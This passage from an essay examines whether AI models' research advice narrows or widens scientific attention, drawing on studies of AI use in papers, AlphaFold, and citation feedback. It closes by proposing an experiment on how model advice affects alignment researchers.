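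Hao and colleagues also count a paper as using AI only if its title or abstract reveals it. Researchers who ask ChatGPT whether an idea is promising will rarely mention this in the abstract, so their papers go into the group without AI. Since 2023, that group has probably contained many papers whose authors consulted a model. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss these uses and call their analysis of recent generative AI preliminary.

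The study is also observational. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already differ in ambition, funding or choice of topic. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the individual advantages remained, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Even a perfect comparison between papers that use AI and papers that don't would not show that science has narrowed. Papers that use electron microscopes probably also cover fewer topics than other papers, but that alone wouldn't mean microscopes had narrowed science. AI would narrow science if scientists used it on popular problems instead of doing more varied work, but not if they did the AI projects in addition to that work.

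An AI tool can also widen a field's attention. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, which scientists otherwise have to work out by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold increased by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They found no such shift yet in early drug development. If scarce data had kept scientists away from these proteins, AlphaFold helped by supplying some. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation that AI research goes where the data are, but it means that whether AI widens or narrows a field's attention depends on the tool.

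Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether a preference shared by models grows stronger with repetition. In each of 11 further rounds, they added the models' own papers to the collection, which grew from 120 papers to 1,440. The models' choices remained more concentrated than chance would produce, but the preference did not grow stronger. However, every paper was equally likely to appear in the next round, no matter how often the models had cited it. In practice, citations make a paper easier to find, which could amplify a small initial preference.

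### Asking for dissent

If a model favors established views, a researcher can ask it to argue for an unusual one. This will often change the answer, since small changes in wording can reverse models' judgments of novelty, but the new answer may not be better. Asking a model to be open to bold ideas might raise its ratings of good and hopeless ideas alike, just as the harsh prompt in *SoundnessBench* lowered approval of both sound and unsound plans.

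Asking for material that the researcher can check is probably more useful. For example, a student with a new variant of the compensation scheme could ask the model for the strongest argument that the objections in *Corrigibility* don't apply to the variant, then check each step. The student could also ask which of the model's objections depend on the variant's details and which would apply to any unusual proposal about shutdown.

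Another option is to train a model on a researcher's own preferences. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that shows a researcher several ideas for the same request and records which ones they prefer. It trains one model to predict these preferences, then trains an idea generator to score well on the predictions. If many researchers had such systems, their models would no longer all favor the same kinds of ideas. But each researcher would get more of what they already like, so they could become more set in their ways even as the field became more varied.

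### Alignment researchers

None of these studies measured the effect of model advice on alignment researchers. *IdeaTaste* covered four fields, but not alignment, Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, and Alemohammad and colleagues tested a single machine-learning topic.

Alignment might be more vulnerable to a pull towards consensus than the fields studied. Much of its theoretical work appears in forum posts, which academic citation counts largely miss. A model that favours highly cited papers could therefore steer a newcomer away from the shutdown problem and towards experiments on current models, even without assessing which is more promising. But alignment experts disagree so much, as they did in the AI-Plans contest, that there may be no single consensus for a model to favour.

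An experiment could test the argument directly. Alignment researchers would describe the project they planned to pursue, then be randomly assigned to discuss it with a model, discuss it with a colleague, or not discuss it at all. A month later, they would describe their plans again. Raters who did not know the assignments would judge whether the plans had moved closer to the field's most popular research programmes. They would also need to judge whether the plans had improved, because some researchers who drop an unusual idea are right to do so.
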